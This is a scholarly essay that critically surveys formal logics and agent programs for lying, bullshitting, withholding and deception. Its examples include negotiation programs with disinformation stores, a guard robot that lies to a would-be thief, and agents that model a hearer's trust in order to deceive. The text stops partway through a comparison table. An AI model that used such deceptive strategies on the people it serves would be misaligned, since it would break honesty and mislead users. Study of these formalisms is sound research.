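All three types of hearer believe an announcement if they have no reason not to, but players of Liar's Dice don't. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues study a simplified version with a coin. Two players, a and b, each stake one euro. Player a tosses the coin and looks at it without showing b. If he announces tails, he loses his euro. If he announces heads, he adds a second euro, and b can either pass and lose her euro, or add a second euro and demand to see the coin. If it shows heads, he wins her two euros, and if it shows tails, she wins his.

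The announcer's best strategy is to announce heads whenever the coin shows heads, and also one third of the time when it shows tails. b's best strategy is to pass one third of the time and challenge otherwise. The announcer then wins a third of a euro per game on average. The paper gives an honest player's average winnings against this opponent as only a sixth, but its own payoff table gives a third, the same as for the liar. Lying is worthwhile because b could exploit a player who never lied. She would pass whenever he announced heads, and his average winnings would fall to zero.

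They then used a model-checking program, which tests whether formulas are true in a given model, to trace the players' beliefs, and found that no announcement ever gave b a false belief. They conclude that lying is not really lying when the players are supposed to do it, but add that it could also be called attempted lying that never succeeds.

The program was bound to produce this result, because in the model an announcement transfers money but doesn't change b's beliefs. The strategies suggest that her beliefs should change. The coin shows heads in half of all games, and a announces heads in all of these. It shows tails in the other half, and he announces heads in a third of those, which is a sixth of all games. So three out of four announcements of heads are true. Before he speaks, b should think heads and tails equally likely, and after he announces heads, she should think heads three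 times as likely as tails. If the coin shows tails, his lie has misled her, though not into a definite belief. The paper acknowledges that its logic is too crude here and suggests adding probabilities.

### Deceiving by doing nothing

On 1 April 1925, Emile Smullyan told his brother Raymond, who later became a logician, that he would deceive him that day as he had never been deceived before. Raymond waited all day, but nothing happened. That night Emile pointed out that Raymond had been deceived after all, because he had expected a deception that never came.

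This left Raymond with a puzzle. If Emile had not deceived him, Raymond had not got what he expected, so Emile had deceived him. If Emile had deceived him, Raymond had got what he expected, so Emile had not deceived him.

Icard's *The Surprise Deception Paradox* analyses the story with plausibility models. On his definition, Raymond is deceived about q when q is true and Raymond believes ¬q. Emile's announcement made Raymond believe that Emile would deceive him only by doing something, because that was the most plausible interpretation. This belief was false, so Emile had deceived him, and the first half of the puzzle starts from a false assumption. The second half fails because Raymond could be right that Emile would deceive him and still be wrong about how.

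The solution is convincing, but Icard's definition of deception by omission is not. He says that Emile deceives Raymond about q by commission if there is some announcement after which Raymond is deceived about q, and by omission if there is no such announcement. The announcement "either it is raining or it isn't" changes nobody's beliefs. If Raymond is already deceived about q, he is still deceived after hearing it, so it meets the condition for commission. Under this definition, therefore, nobody can deceive Raymond by omission about anything he is actually deceived about. A better definition would have to compare what Emile did that day with what Raymond expected him to do.

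### Deceiving the eye

An estate agent can hide cracked tiles under a rug without making a statement. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) handles such cases with a logic that has separate actions for telling and showing. The logic also separates seeing from believing. One formula means that agent b sees that p, another that she sees that ¬p, and neither implies that she believes what she sees. The two formulas cannot both be true, but both can be false if she isn't looking.

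Their example is a magic trick called the French Drop. The magician holds a coin in her left hand and pretends to pass it to her right, but keeps it in her left.

1. At the start the magician sees and believes that the coin is in her left hand. The audience does not know whether it is in her left hand, her right hand or neither.
2. She performs a misleading showing of "the coin is in my right hand and not in my left". The audience now sees this, in the sense of having that visual impression, and believes it. Her own beliefs do not change.
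3. She opens her left hand, which is a genuine showing. The audience now sees and believes the truth.

This works well for the rug, because the customer seems to see a sound floor. It works less well for the estate agent's expert manner, because the customer sees a good suit and only infers that he has experience.

Icard and Fervari also define concealment, in a verbal and a visual form. Let ⟨tell_a p⟩q mean that a is able to tell b honestly that p, and that q is true afterwards. In the verbal form, a conceals p from b when

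B_a p ∧ B_b ¬p ∧ ¬⟨tell_a p⟩B_b ¬p

The third part is supposed to mean that she would stop believing ¬p if he told her the truth. But the logic inherits the problem of hearers who lose all their arrows, and no agent can satisfy the formula:

1. Suppose that a believes p and b believes ¬p. All of b's arrows lead to worlds where p is false.
2. If a honestly tells her that p, the logic deletes her arrows to those worlds, and she has none left.
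3. She then believes everything, including ¬p, so the third part of the formula is false.

The visual form, by contrast, is too broad. Its third part is always true, because a genuine showing always removes the false impression, so the form requires only that a sees that p while b sees that ¬p. It therefore counts a stagehand who can see the coin from behind the magician as concealing it from the audience, even if he is only standing there.

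### What leaving out the intention costs

Sakama has also defined deception in terms of agent announcements. With ⟨lie_a p⟩ meaning that a is able to lie to b on p and that what follows is then true, a simple formula of this kind is

¬p ∧ ¬B_b p ∧ ⟨lie_a p⟩B_b p

The formula holds when the statement is false, b does not yet believe it, and she would believe it after the lie. This excludes the customer who watched builders next door and was already convinced, a case that the causal operator of Sakama and colleagues includes. It also excludes lies that keep a doubtful customer from changing her mind. More seriously, the formula describes what a lie would do, so it is true of an estate agent who could deceive her but says nothing. The model would need a record of past events to represent that he has deceived her.

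These logics also do not represent who caused an event. Van Ditmarsch points out that they cannot distinguish a lie that a tells b from an event that nobody performs and that a and b merely observe differently.

Almost none of this work formalizes the intention to deceive. Icard says openly that he assumes Emile has it. Icard and Fervari say that their magician misleads the audience intentionally because the precondition of her action is true. But that precondition requires only that what she shows is false and that she sees it is false. An estate agent who can see that a flat is unrenovated and forgets a paint tin in the hall may also meet it, without intending to make anyone think the flat has been renovated.

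Leaving out the intention also limits what a hearer can infer. Suppose that Anne, who has 2, begins the number game by lying that she knows Bill's number. Bill has 3, so he knows that Anne has 2 or 4 and that she couldn't know his number in either case. He therefore doesn't believe her, and if he is sceptical, he remains undecided between 2 and 4 in this logic. Van Ditmarsch remarks that Bill nevertheless has some reason to guess 2. If Anne had 2, she would have thought that Bill might have 1 and might believe her, whereas if she had 4, she would have known that he wouldn't believe her.

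Bill's reasoning assumes that people lie in order to be believed. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues suggest representing that intention with a second set of arrows, much as BIC does. One could then add I_a B_b p to the preconditions for a lie, which would exclude actors and jokers. Bill would still have to assume that Anne would not try to convince somebody she knew she couldn't, because in BIC people can intend something they are certain will not happen.

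## What the belief, intention and communication operators get wrong

One of BIC's rules puts C_ab in front of any theorem, so everyone is always communicating every theorem to everyone else. For example, C_ab(p ∨ ¬p) is always true, so an estate agent who has said nothing is still telling the customer that the flat is either renovated or not. Similar rules for belief and intention make him believe every theorem and intend the customer to believe it, so Sakama and colleagues can prove that he communicates them all with intentional sincerity. They explain the rule by saying that agents who share a logic share its theorems, and they need it for their completeness result.

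The rule does little harm on its own, because a truth of logic gives the customer no information about the flat. It becomes a problem when combined with axiom K.

### From "p" to "p or q"

Suppose that the estate agent lies to the customer on p, and that he believes q, "the owner is a retired bank robber", to be false. Then he also lies to her on "p or q":

1. p → (p ∨ q) is a tautology, so by the rule for theorems C_ab(p → (p ∨ q)) is true. Together with C_ab p, axiom K for communication gives C_ab(p ∨ q).
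2. B_a ¬p and B_a ¬q are true. Belief is closed under consequence, so B_a ¬(p ∨ q) is true.
3. By the same reasoning as in step 1, B_b p → B_b(p ∨ q) is a theorem. Intention is closed under consequence too, so I_a B_b p gives I_a B_b(p ∨ q).

Suppose a man lies to a woman that a flat is renovated, and believes that its owner is not a retired bank robber. The definition then implies that he has also lied to her that either the flat is renovated or the owner is a retired bank robber, even if he has never mentioned the owner. The same follows for any other sentence he believes false. The derivation uses only axiom K and the rules for theorems, so changing D, 4, 5 or the bridge axioms would not block it. It also works for lies about truthfulness, and its first two steps are enough for the simpler definition C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p.

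The result is just as odd if he believes q, for example that the flat is near the station. He then believes "p or q", communicates it and intends her to believe it, so it counts as intentional sincere communication. If he has no opinion on q, "p or q" counts as intentional bullshit. He therefore counts as lying, bullshitting and speaking sincerely when he says one false thing about the flat.

### Weaker operators for communication

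Weakening C_ab is enough to block the result, because step 1 then fails, but dropping only the rule for theorems does not weaken it enough. Suppose C_ab still obeys K and still treats logically equivalent sentences alike. If the estate agent says that the flat is renovated or not, he communicates every tautology, because all tautologies are equivalent. One of them is p → (p ∨ q), so K gives C_ab(p ∨ q) again.

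*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) mentions Brian Chellas's minimal models, a semantics without either principle, as a partial remedy for similar problems with belief and intention. In a minimal model, each world has a list of sets of worlds instead of arrows. C_ab p is true at a world if the set of worlds where p is true is on that world's list for a and b. The set for "p or q" is larger and need not be on the list.

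Some theorems about lying survive this change. Proving that one lie makes a whole conjunction a lie requires the principle that anyone who communicates p and communicates q also communicates "p and q", and we can add that principle as an axiom.

Splitting a conjunction is harder. If the estate agent says that the flat is renovated and near the station, he has surely told the customer that it is renovated. But an axiom that allows this brings back the unwanted disjunctions:

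1. p is logically equivalent to p ∧ (p ∨ q), so C_ab p gives C_ab(p ∧ (p ∨ q)).
2. Splitting the conjunction gives C_ab(p ∨ q).

Without the axiom, a seller could avoid lying on any particular sentence by joining it to another with "and", because he would then be lying only on the conjunction.

C_ab has to distinguish between logically equivalent sentences to keep the splitting and block the disjunction. One could list sentences instead of sets of worlds, but then one has to decide which rewordings make the same statement. Changing "renovated and near the station" to "near the station and renovated" presumably leaves the statement the same, while changing "renovated" to "renovated, and either renovated or owned by a bank robber" presumably makes a different one.

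### Hearers who never miss a consequence

Agents in BIC believe everything that follows from what they believe, a property known as logical omniscience. This makes some common kinds of deception impossible.

Suppose that clause 4 of a contract requires the buyer to pay for a new roof unless the building has a repair fund, and clause 19 states that it has none. The buyer reads and believes both clauses but never puts them together. The seller was counting on this. In BIC, he has communicated that she will pay for the roof, because this follows from the clauses. He is therefore not withholding it. She also believes that she will pay, because she believes the clauses. If he intends her to believe the clauses, he cannot also intend her to miss the conclusion, because his intentions are closed under consequence and axiom D rules out contradictory ones.

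Sakama and colleagues cite Clark's "lying machine" (2010), a program that builds arguments around common errors in human reasoning and that reliably deceived ordinary people in experiments. These arguments would deceive no one in BIC, because its agents are logically omniscient. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge omniscience as a basic difficulty of possible-worlds semantics and leave it unsolved.

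### Side effects

A patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that the drilling will hurt, without intending to be in pain, and the dentist need not intend to hurt her. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the "side effect" or "package deal" problem. Allowing for such cases is one of the requirements on a theory of intention that logicians took from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Rao and Georgeff credit the tooth example to Cohen and Levesque.

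The distinction matters for deception because people often expect to cause false beliefs that they do not intend to cause. Suppose the customer asks about dust in the hall, and the estate agent truthfully explains that builders were there last month. He expects her to conclude, wrongly, that the flat is renovated, but he only wants to explain the dust. If the logic made agents intend every effect they foresee, he would intend to deceive her.

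BIC avoids this form of the problem. The formula

I_a p ∧ B_a(p → q) → I_a q

is not a theorem, because intention arrows can lead to worlds that the agent's belief arrows never reach. The patient's belief arrows all lead to worlds where fillings hurt, while her intention arrow can lead to a world with a painless filling. She then intends the filling without intending the pain.

BIC does have the side-effect problem when the side effect follows by logic alone, because if p → q is a theorem, so is I_a p → I_a q. Suppose a logician writes I_a(B_b p ∧ ¬p) to express that the estate agent intends the customer to be mistaken. This implies I_a ¬p, so the estate agent intends the flat to be unrenovated. But he may wish that it were renovated, since he could then sell it honestly. The standard formula, I_a B_b p, avoids this by leaving the falsity of p out of the intention.

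Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, also set out to keep foreseen side effects out of an agent's intentions. They build intention from goals that an agent keeps. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition of such a persistent goal:

- The agent chooses that p will be true later.
- It believes that p is not true now.
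- It will not give up the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

The patient may have pain among her goals, because every future she considers possible contains it. But if she learned about anaesthetics, she would drop that goal and still want the filling, so the pain is not a persistent goal. This argument works less well for a patient who never stops believing that drilling hurts. Rao and Georgeff insist that a logic should not treat her as intending the pain either, and Creel and colleagues say that "some vestige" of the side-effect problem remains in Cohen and Levesque's theory.

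The second condition usefully prevents anyone from having a persistent goal that the flat be either renovated or not, because nobody believes that this is false now. But it also rules out the goal of an estate agent who lies to maintain a doubtful customer's existing belief.

Rao and Georgeff's own logic handles the tooth example much as BIC does. It allows intention worlds that do not match any belief world, so an agent need not intend what it believes follows from its intentions, although it still intends all their logical consequences. Unlike BIC, it also requires an agent to believe that what it intends is an option. If we added an operator for the hearer's beliefs, it would follow that the crime boss does not intend to convince the informant. In BIC, we have to stipulate this.

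### What the language leaves out

BIC has no degrees of belief. Suppose an estate agent says that a flat is renovated but thinks there is only a one in ten chance that it is. In BIC, he must either believe that it is not renovated, in which case he is lying, or have no opinion, in which case he is bullshitting. According to Heidenreich, De Rosis and colleagues (2003) instead define lies by conditional probabilities over an agent's beliefs. They tried out deceptive strategies in a simplified version of Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass as human.

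Degrees of belief would also limit the "p or q" result. Suppose an agent disbelieves a sentence when he gives it a probability of at most 10%, and that p, q and r are independent sentences with a probability of 5% each. He then disbelieves "p or q", which has a probability of 9.75%, but not "p or q or r", which has a probability of about 14%. A lie on p would still imply a lie on "p or q", but not on every longer disjunction. Similarly, someone who writes a brochure with a hundred independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, could believe every claim without believing the whole brochure, which has a 37% chance of being free of errors. The drawbacks are that somebody has to choose the threshold, and that believing p and believing q no longer guarantees believing both together.

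BIC also leaves out time. Sakama and colleagues say their intention operator covers only what an agent intends to do now, so it cannot describe an estate agent who plans to plant an invoice on Monday and lie about it on Friday. Rao and Georgeff represent the future as a tree, with branches for an agent's options, and distinguish three ways of being committed to a plan. Under their definitions, a blindly committed liar would keep trying until he thinks the customer believes him. A single-minded liar would also stop if he thinks she never will, and an open-minded one if he no longer has the goal of convincing her.

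Adding time can create new problems. Creel and colleagues report Munindar Singh's objection that, in Cohen and Levesque's theory, nobody can intentionally perform the same type of action twice in a row, because an agent must believe that a persistent goal is not yet true. An estate agent who says "it's renovated" twice in a row would therefore not say it intentionally the second time. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected outcome. The second statement can then be intentional if he makes it to overcome a doubt that remained after the first.

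BIC also lacks duties to inform, so it cannot distinguish discreet silence from guilty silence. The usual operator O, for what ought to be the case, is normal and so has the same problem with "or". If the estate agent ought to tell the customer that the flat has damp, then he ought to tell her that it has damp or a ghost, which in BIC he can do by telling her that it has a ghost.

BIC has no operator for the hearer's trust, but it can express Liau's cautious trust:

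B_b((C_ab p → B_a p) ∧ (B_a p → p))

As a formula in BIC, cautious trust is too lenient. A customer who is certain that the estate agent has not said p and does not believe p meets the condition, even if she thinks him a habitual liar, because both conditionals are then trivially true for her. Sakama and colleagues report that Liau thought cautious trust too strict for ordinary purposes and used a weaker, undefined trust operator.

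Finally, C_ab applies to a sentence whose meaning is already settled. Suppose the estate agent says that the flat "has been done up". He knows that it has had a coat of paint and expects the customer to think that it has been rewired. Before applying BIC, we must decide whether p is about paint, in which case he believes what he says, or about wiring, in which case he is lying. The formula doesn't represent the fact that he chose the words because they could mean either.

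### Eighty-one ways to mislead

Ismail and Attia, in *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion*, include implied meaning in the definition itself. They define what it is for a hearer to judge that an event is misleading:

1. In the event, a source conveys p.
2. Together with what the hearer takes to be common ground, the source's conveying p defeasibly implies q, which means that further information could cancel the implication.
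3. Either q is false or the source does not believe q.

This definition handles John's half-truth better than BIC's conditional does, because news of the bankruptcy would cancel the implication. But it is much broader than deception. The source can be a faulty sensor or an honestly mistaken person, and the hearer need not be deceived. In one example, a student claims to have spent the night working on a dissertation, but the professor saw the student at a party. The claim counts as misleading even though the professor does not believe it.

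Ismail and Attia then distinguish cases along four dimensions, each with three values:

| Dimension | Least damaging to trust | Middle | Most damaging to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The source intends not to harm the hearer. | no intention either way | It intends to harm her. |
| Deception | It intends not to deceive her. | no intention either way | It intends to deceive her. |
| Belief | It believes p. | no belief either way | It believes ¬p. |
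| Effect | Believing q is good for her. | neutral | Believing q is bad for her. |

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and they found a realistic example for each. In the worst example, Steve tells his colleague Ashley that there is no meeting tomorrow. He knows there is one and wants to damage her career, and she is penalised for missing it. If she uses the free time to do excellent work and gets a raise, the lie ranks two places lower.

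They conclude that a logic of misleading needs belief, desire, intention and causality. Intention to harm, for example, involves causing something that the hearer does not want. BIC has only belief and intention. The logic they sketch borrows BIC's axioms for these two, so its agents are still logically omniscient. But conveying is not a normal operator in their logic, so a source that conveys p does not automatically convey "p or q". Their definition of misleading also applies to events instead of sentences, so a statement that implies many false disjunctions is still only one misleading event.

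The ranking is less convincing. It numbers the cases from 0 to 80 by how much they damage trust, with harm counting most, followed by deception, belief and effect. A difference in one dimension always outweighs any differences in the dimensions below it. In case 26, Steve gets the only place on an internship and hides this from Ashley to spare her feelings, so she misses the chance to apply for another. A faulty sensor has no beliefs or intentions, so it takes the middle value on three dimensions and never ranks below 39. A broken thermometer whose error happened to help Ashley would therefore rank as more damaging to her trust than Steve's lie. The experiments that Ismail and Attia cite suggest that willingness to harm damages trust more than deception itself, but this does not support a strict order of priority.

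### Rules in place of possible worlds

The cognitive event calculus uses explicit rules of inference instead of possible worlds. It extends the event calculus, a logic in which events start and end states of affairs, with operators for what agents perceive, believe, know, intend and say. Each belief has a time, so B(b, t, p) means that b believes p at time t. An intention has two times, one for when the agent has it and one for when the agent will act. Its formulas can therefore express that the customer did not believe q before the lie and believed it afterwards. Sakama and colleagues' maxims for liars needed this kind of statement, which BIC could not express.

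In 2015, Licato used the calculus to represent nested beliefs in a deception from the television series *Breaking Bad*. In *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, Fowler, Thieme and Licato apply the calculus to a robot that guards a laboratory. A would-be thief asks the robot for the key. The robot has the key but must avoid conflict, so it says it gave the key to the building's secretary. Fowler and colleagues call this strategic deception, in which an agent gets another to believe one falsehood as a reason for believing a second, in order to reach a goal. Here the second falsehood is that the robot no longer has the key, and the goal is for the thief to stop asking.

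In this calculus, drawing a conclusion is an action that an agent may or may not take, so a buyer can believe clauses 4 and 19 without believing that she will pay for the roof. Similarly, saying p does not imply saying "p or q" unless someone adds a rule for it. But the results then depend on which rules the calculus includes, and some of these are questionable.

The proof that the robot succeeds goes straight from the thief's belief that the secretary has the key to his intention to stop asking. The rule for that step requires him to believe that the robot does not have the key, but the proof never derives this belief. The missing step is easy to supply, but it is the kind of inference that the calculus is supposed to make explicit. The final rule also counts the deception as successful if the robot acts to deceive the thief and the thief does what the robot wanted, so it would also apply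 if he left because he heard a police siren.

Fowler and colleagues assume that agents trust each other until they catch someone deceiving them. Hearers in their calculus adopt any statement that is consistent with what they already believe, much like van Ditmarsch's sceptical hearers. The calculus therefore explains when beliefs change better than BIC does, but its rules do not explain why anyone should believe the robot.

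### Whether an idealised definition is good enough

Sakama and colleagues defend their definitions as capturing the "declarative kernels" of many forms of dishonesty. This aim is reasonable because a definition of lying might describe its essential structure even if it exaggerates how well people reason, just as physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes.

This defence makes sense for belief, because a better reasoner would believe more of the consequences of what she believes. It does not justify the "p or q" result for communication, because better reasoning would not make her say more of the consequences of what she says. An estate agent with unlimited intelligence could still say "the flat is renovated" and stop there, so closing communication under consequence does not describe an ideal speaker.

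Sakama and colleagues can reply that a speaker communicates "implicitly" whatever his sentence implies, since they assume this. C_ab p is then about the information in a statement instead of the act of making it. The estate agent has also communicated "renovated or owned by a bank robber", and if the customer believes him, she has a false belief about that too. This is a sensible way to trace which false beliefs a lie can produce, but it is not enough to define lying, because the traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, requires the liar to make a statement. The estate agent made a statement about the flat, but he made none about bank robbers. If every falsehood implied by his remark counted as a separate lie, a marketplace that fined sellers for each lie would have to fine him without limit for that one remark.

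The repair leaves most of the definition alone. Let S_ab p mean that a actually states p to b, without closing S_ab under consequence, and define a lie as

S_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p

The estate agent still intends the customer to believe "p or q", but he has not stated it, so it does not count as a lie. If he states a conjunction, one can still use C_ab to work out what else he has conveyed. The defence therefore supports the definition's three-part structure, but not the operator in its first part.

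The buyer who overlooked the roof is a harder case for the defence. If we replace C_ab with S_ab, we can say that the seller never stated that the buyer would pay. But if the buyer's beliefs are closed under consequence, she still believes that she would pay, so the idealisation rules out the oversight that the seller exploited.

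## Definitions built into agent programs, dialogues and argument systems

In a marketplace where programs trade flats, a message usually consists of its content and a performative, a label such as "assert", "request" or "promise" that identifies the kind of message. The estate agent's program would send assert(p), where p is "the flat is newly renovated". FIPA-ACL, the standard language for such messages, builds sincerity into its assertions, so the estate agent's remark would be a misuse of "assert" and not a lie. Agents using FIPA-ACL may also assume that everyone else is sincere, which makes it no use for electronic commerce or any other kind of negotiation, according to a criticism that Sakama and colleagues quote.

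Sklar, Parsons and Davies point out in *When is it okay to lie?* that a program using a "lie" performative would reveal its dishonesty, because the receiver of lie(p) sees the performative as well as the content. Designers have therefore left the messages unchanged and built the dishonesty into the program that sends them.

### Reasoning from altered facts

Sakama, Son and Pontelli (2011), in *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation Among Dishonest Agents*, give a negotiating program a stock of false and unsupported claims to use when the truth will not get it what it wants. Heidenreich presents a simplified version from a talk that Sakama gave in 2012. The set K contains what the agent believes, and the set D, its disinformation, contains sentences that K refutes or leaves undecided. If the agent wants to put forward a conclusion that does not follow from K, it can leave out part of K, add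 part of D, and reason from the result:

(K \ Out) ∪ In

Out is what the agent leaves out, and In is what it adds. The agent is lying if K refutes at least one sentence in In. It is bullshitting if In is not empty but K refutes none of its sentences, and withholding information if In is empty.

Suppose the estate agent believes that the flat is unrenovated and on a side street, and that the last tenant left because of noisy neighbours. He has never looked at the wiring. He also accepts three rules: a renovated flat is worth the asking price, a flat with new wiring is worth the asking price, and a flat on a side street is quiet unless there is evidence of noise.

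| What he wants to claim | Out | In | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flat is worth the price. | "The flat is not renovated." | "The flat is renovated." | lie |
| The flat is worth the price. | nothing | "The wiring is new." | bullshit |
| The flat is quiet. | "The last tenant left because of the noise." | nothing | withholding |

The last row works because "unless" in a logic program means "unless the program can derive otherwise". Removing a fact can therefore produce a new conclusion, which never happens in BIC. John's half-truth about his permanent position has the same form. With the rule "a permanent position brings a stable income unless the company is failing", he has to leave out the bankruptcy to get the conclusion he wants, whereas under BIC's conditional he had no reason to hide it.

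Heidenreich finds that these definitions meet all his conditions for lying, although the statement, the hearer and the intention are only implicit. He reasons that the agent alters its facts only to tell somebody something it could not otherwise tell them. He seems too generous in counting the hearer as implicit, because the program works out what follows from the speaker's altered facts using the speaker's own rules. It will therefore recommend the lie about renovation even if the customer thinks that renovated flats are overpriced.

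The definitions also disagree with BIC about some combinations of statements. Suppose the colleague knows that only one of two flats is renovated, but not which, and tells a customer that both are. In BIC, he is lying about the conjunction. Under these definitions, he is only bullshitting, because K refutes neither statement on its own. To classify this as a lie, the program would have to test In as a whole instead of one sentence at a time.

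The full version adds hypotheses that the agent may adopt and a ranking in which it prefers its settled beliefs to hypotheses, hypotheses to bullshit, and bullshit to lies. This ranking affects what a program says, unlike the maxims for dishonest agents in BIC, which turned out to be theorems that even a compulsive liar satisfies. An estate agent who follows the ranking will claim that the wiring is new before he claims that the flat is renovated.

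The 2011 paper works through an example in which a buyer in a camera shop wants a good camera by a certain maker at a discount. The seller says the maker's camera is good, without knowing whether it is, and offers a student discount. When the buyer turns out not to be a student, the seller recommends another maker's camera and says it is good too, though he knows it is poor. The buyer gets the lowest price by agreeing to join a mailing list that he does not want to join.

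The framework classes the buyer's last move as bullshit, because his program contains nothing about the mailing list. In BIC, agents always know what they intend, so "I'd like to join" would be a lie. The treatment of hypotheses is also questionable. A sentence counts as bullshit only if neither it nor its negation belongs to any set of beliefs the agent could adopt. If the careless colleague's program lists "the flat is renovated" as a hypothesis he may adopt, the sentence belongs to one such set, so the framework doesn't count him as dishonest when he asserts it.

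Sakama and colleagues implemented the framework in ASP-Prolog, a logic programming system. They also proved that a negotiation always ends if at least one side never gives the same response twice to the same proposal. An agent that is dishonest only as a last resort may get a worse deal than it could have got by lying, or no deal at all. In the camera shop example, the sale fails at the final step unless the seller repeats his lie about quality.

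A companion paper, *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* (Sakama, 2011), distinguishes leading somebody to a wrong conclusion from preventing them from finding the right explanation. Most definitions overlook the second kind of dishonesty. For example, a customer who smells fresh paint might guess that it covers damp. If the estate agent keeps quiet about a leak, the customer is less likely to make that guess, even if she never settles on a false explanation.

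### Changing the conditions for "assert"

Sklar and colleagues work with dialogues in which the hearer can challenge any assertion and the speaker must then give reasons. In the honest version, a speaker a may assert p to a hearer b only if a has an acceptable argument for p. An argument is acceptable if nothing undercuts it, or if other arguments undercut everything that does. Its premises can come from a's beliefs, Σ_a, and from b's commitment store, CS_b, which records what b has said in the dialogue and is prepared to defend.

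To allow lies, they give a a set J_ab of false justifications to use with b. A lie is then an ordinary assertion of p made under two conditions:

1. a has an acceptable argument for ¬p from Σ_a ∪ CS_b.
2. a has an acceptable argument for p from Σ_a ∪ CS_b ∪ J_ab.

Afterwards p joins a's public commitments, just as it would after an honest assertion. If the customer asks why the estate agent says the flat is renovated, he can answer from J_ab that the builders finished in May. She may challenge that too, so one lie can require several more. He keeps a separate set for each customer, and a lie stays in the set until he retracts it.

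This definition requires a statement and an addressee, and Heidenreich accepts that it also requires a belief that the statement is false. It does not require an intention to deceive. That suits one of its intended uses, a simulated classroom in which a teacher asserts a wrong solution so that a pupil will object and explain why. The teacher is not lying on the traditional definition. The student who tells the dean "I did not cheat" is lying under the new conditions, because J_ab may contain only the statement itself, a case Sklar and colleagues call a barefaced lie.

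The belief condition is less reliable than Heidenreich suggests. Condition 1 lets a use premises from b. If the customer says that a friend saw the old kitchen last week, the careless colleague may have an acceptable argument that the flat is unrenovated, although he has no opinion of his own. Condition 2 also seems too strict, because the premises still include the speaker's real beliefs. The estate agent's story must remain acceptable despite the surveyor's report in his drawer, which the customer has never seen.

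A bullshitter cannot speak under these rules. If the colleague has no acceptable argument for p or for ¬p, he meets the conditions for neither honest assertion nor lying.

### Arguments the speaker does not have

A third approach, based on Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation, ignores the content of arguments. It represents a debate as a diagram of arguments, with arrows showing which defeats which. One standard way to settle a debate, the grounded semantics, first accepts every argument that nothing defeats, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and so on. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) treats such debates as games between self-interested agents.

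Let Arg_a be the set of arguments that agent a can really put forward, and Rev_a the set that it reveals. In Heidenreich's account of this work, a lies if Rev_a contains any argument outside Arg_a. It withholds information if Rev_a is only part of Arg_a and a does better than it would have by revealing everything.

The definition of lying does not distinguish lies from bullshit. An argument may be missing from Arg_a because a thinks it is wrong or because a does not know whether it is right, and the diagram is the same in both cases. Heidenreich therefore finds that the definition does not meet the untruthfulness condition. He allows that the intention to deceive may be implicit, since the agent presumably wants the others to accept what it has made up. He also thinks the definition of withholding fits half-truths better, because the agent reveals some true information for its own advantage.

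### Programs that model the hearer

The logic programs and the argument diagrams classify what a speaker does without representing what the hearer thinks. Agent-oriented programming languages can represent both. A program in such a language has an explicit store of beliefs, so it can look up what it believes about p. Saying p counts as sincere if the agent believes p, as lying if it believes ¬p, and as bullshit if it believes neither.

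In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018) implemented an agent that can lie, bullshit and deceive in a car-sale scenario. They distinguish deceiving from lying because a deceiver may use any statement, true or false, that will lead the hearer to a false conclusion. Their agent acts with complete certainty about the hearer and does not simulate her reasoning to find the best thing to say.

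Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, added both uncertainty and a simulation of the hearer's reasoning. They define deception as an agent's intention to make another believe something the agent believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal. The deceiver starts with some beliefs about the hearer's beliefs. It adds each possible answer to its model of the hearer and works out what she would conclude.

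It then estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers, each between 0 and 1: how far the hearer trusts it, how skilled it is at reading that trust, and how confident it is in its model of her. A reckless deceiver goes ahead if the product is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous hearer believes an answer if her trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if hers is at least 0.75. If her trust is below her threshold, she believes the opposite of what she hears.

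Here is their main example, transferred to the flat:

1. The estate agent believes that the flat is unrenovated. He wants the customer to conclude that she should buy it, which he thinks she shouldn't, and he knows she will conclude this if she thinks it is renovated.
2. She asks whether it is. He simulates both answers and finds that only "yes" leads her to the conclusion he wants.
3. Her trust is 0.4, his skill 0.8 and his confidence 0.8, so his estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. He is cautious, so he tells her the truth.
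4. She is sceptical, and 0.4 is below her threshold. She decides that the flat must be renovated, and that she should buy it.

Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and consider it their most significant result because it suggests that scepticism can harm the sceptic. But their tables show the same outcome for a credulous hearer whose trust is below 0.25. The outcome comes from the rule that a distrustful hearer believes the opposite of what the speaker says. Someone who distrusts an estate agent is unlikely to conclude that a property has been renovated because the agent says it hasn't. The result would disappear if distrustful hearers stayed undecided, as van Ditmarsch's sceptical hearers do when they reject a statement about which they have no opinion.

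In the model, whether a lie works depends only on the hearer's trust and her threshold, so the deceiver's skill and confidence affect only whether he tries. A cautious deceiver lies only if the product of trust, skill and confidence is at least 0.75. This hardly ever happens, since even three values of 0.9 give a product of only 0.73. When he does lie, he always succeeds, because the product can reach 0.75 only if the hearer's trust is at least that high.

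The model was implemented in Jason, an agent-oriented language that records the source of each belief. The implementation's rule for deceptive answers has the agent answer p if it knows that the hearer has no opinion on p and would infer q from p, and if it is confident enough of success. This rule describes persuasion, because it does not require the agent to believe that q is false. An honest estate agent who wants to convince a customer of something true would also satisfy it.

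The table compares the approaches using Heidenreich's conditions, with the corrections above. The first three rows concern lying and the last concerns deception.

| Approach | a makes a statement to b | a believes that what he puts across is false | a intends b to believe it | Separates lies from bullshit | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakama and colleagues, altered facts | implicit | yes | implicit | yes | a negotiation program |
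| Sklar and colleagues, changed "assert" | yes | usually | no | has no place for bullshit | rules for dialogues |
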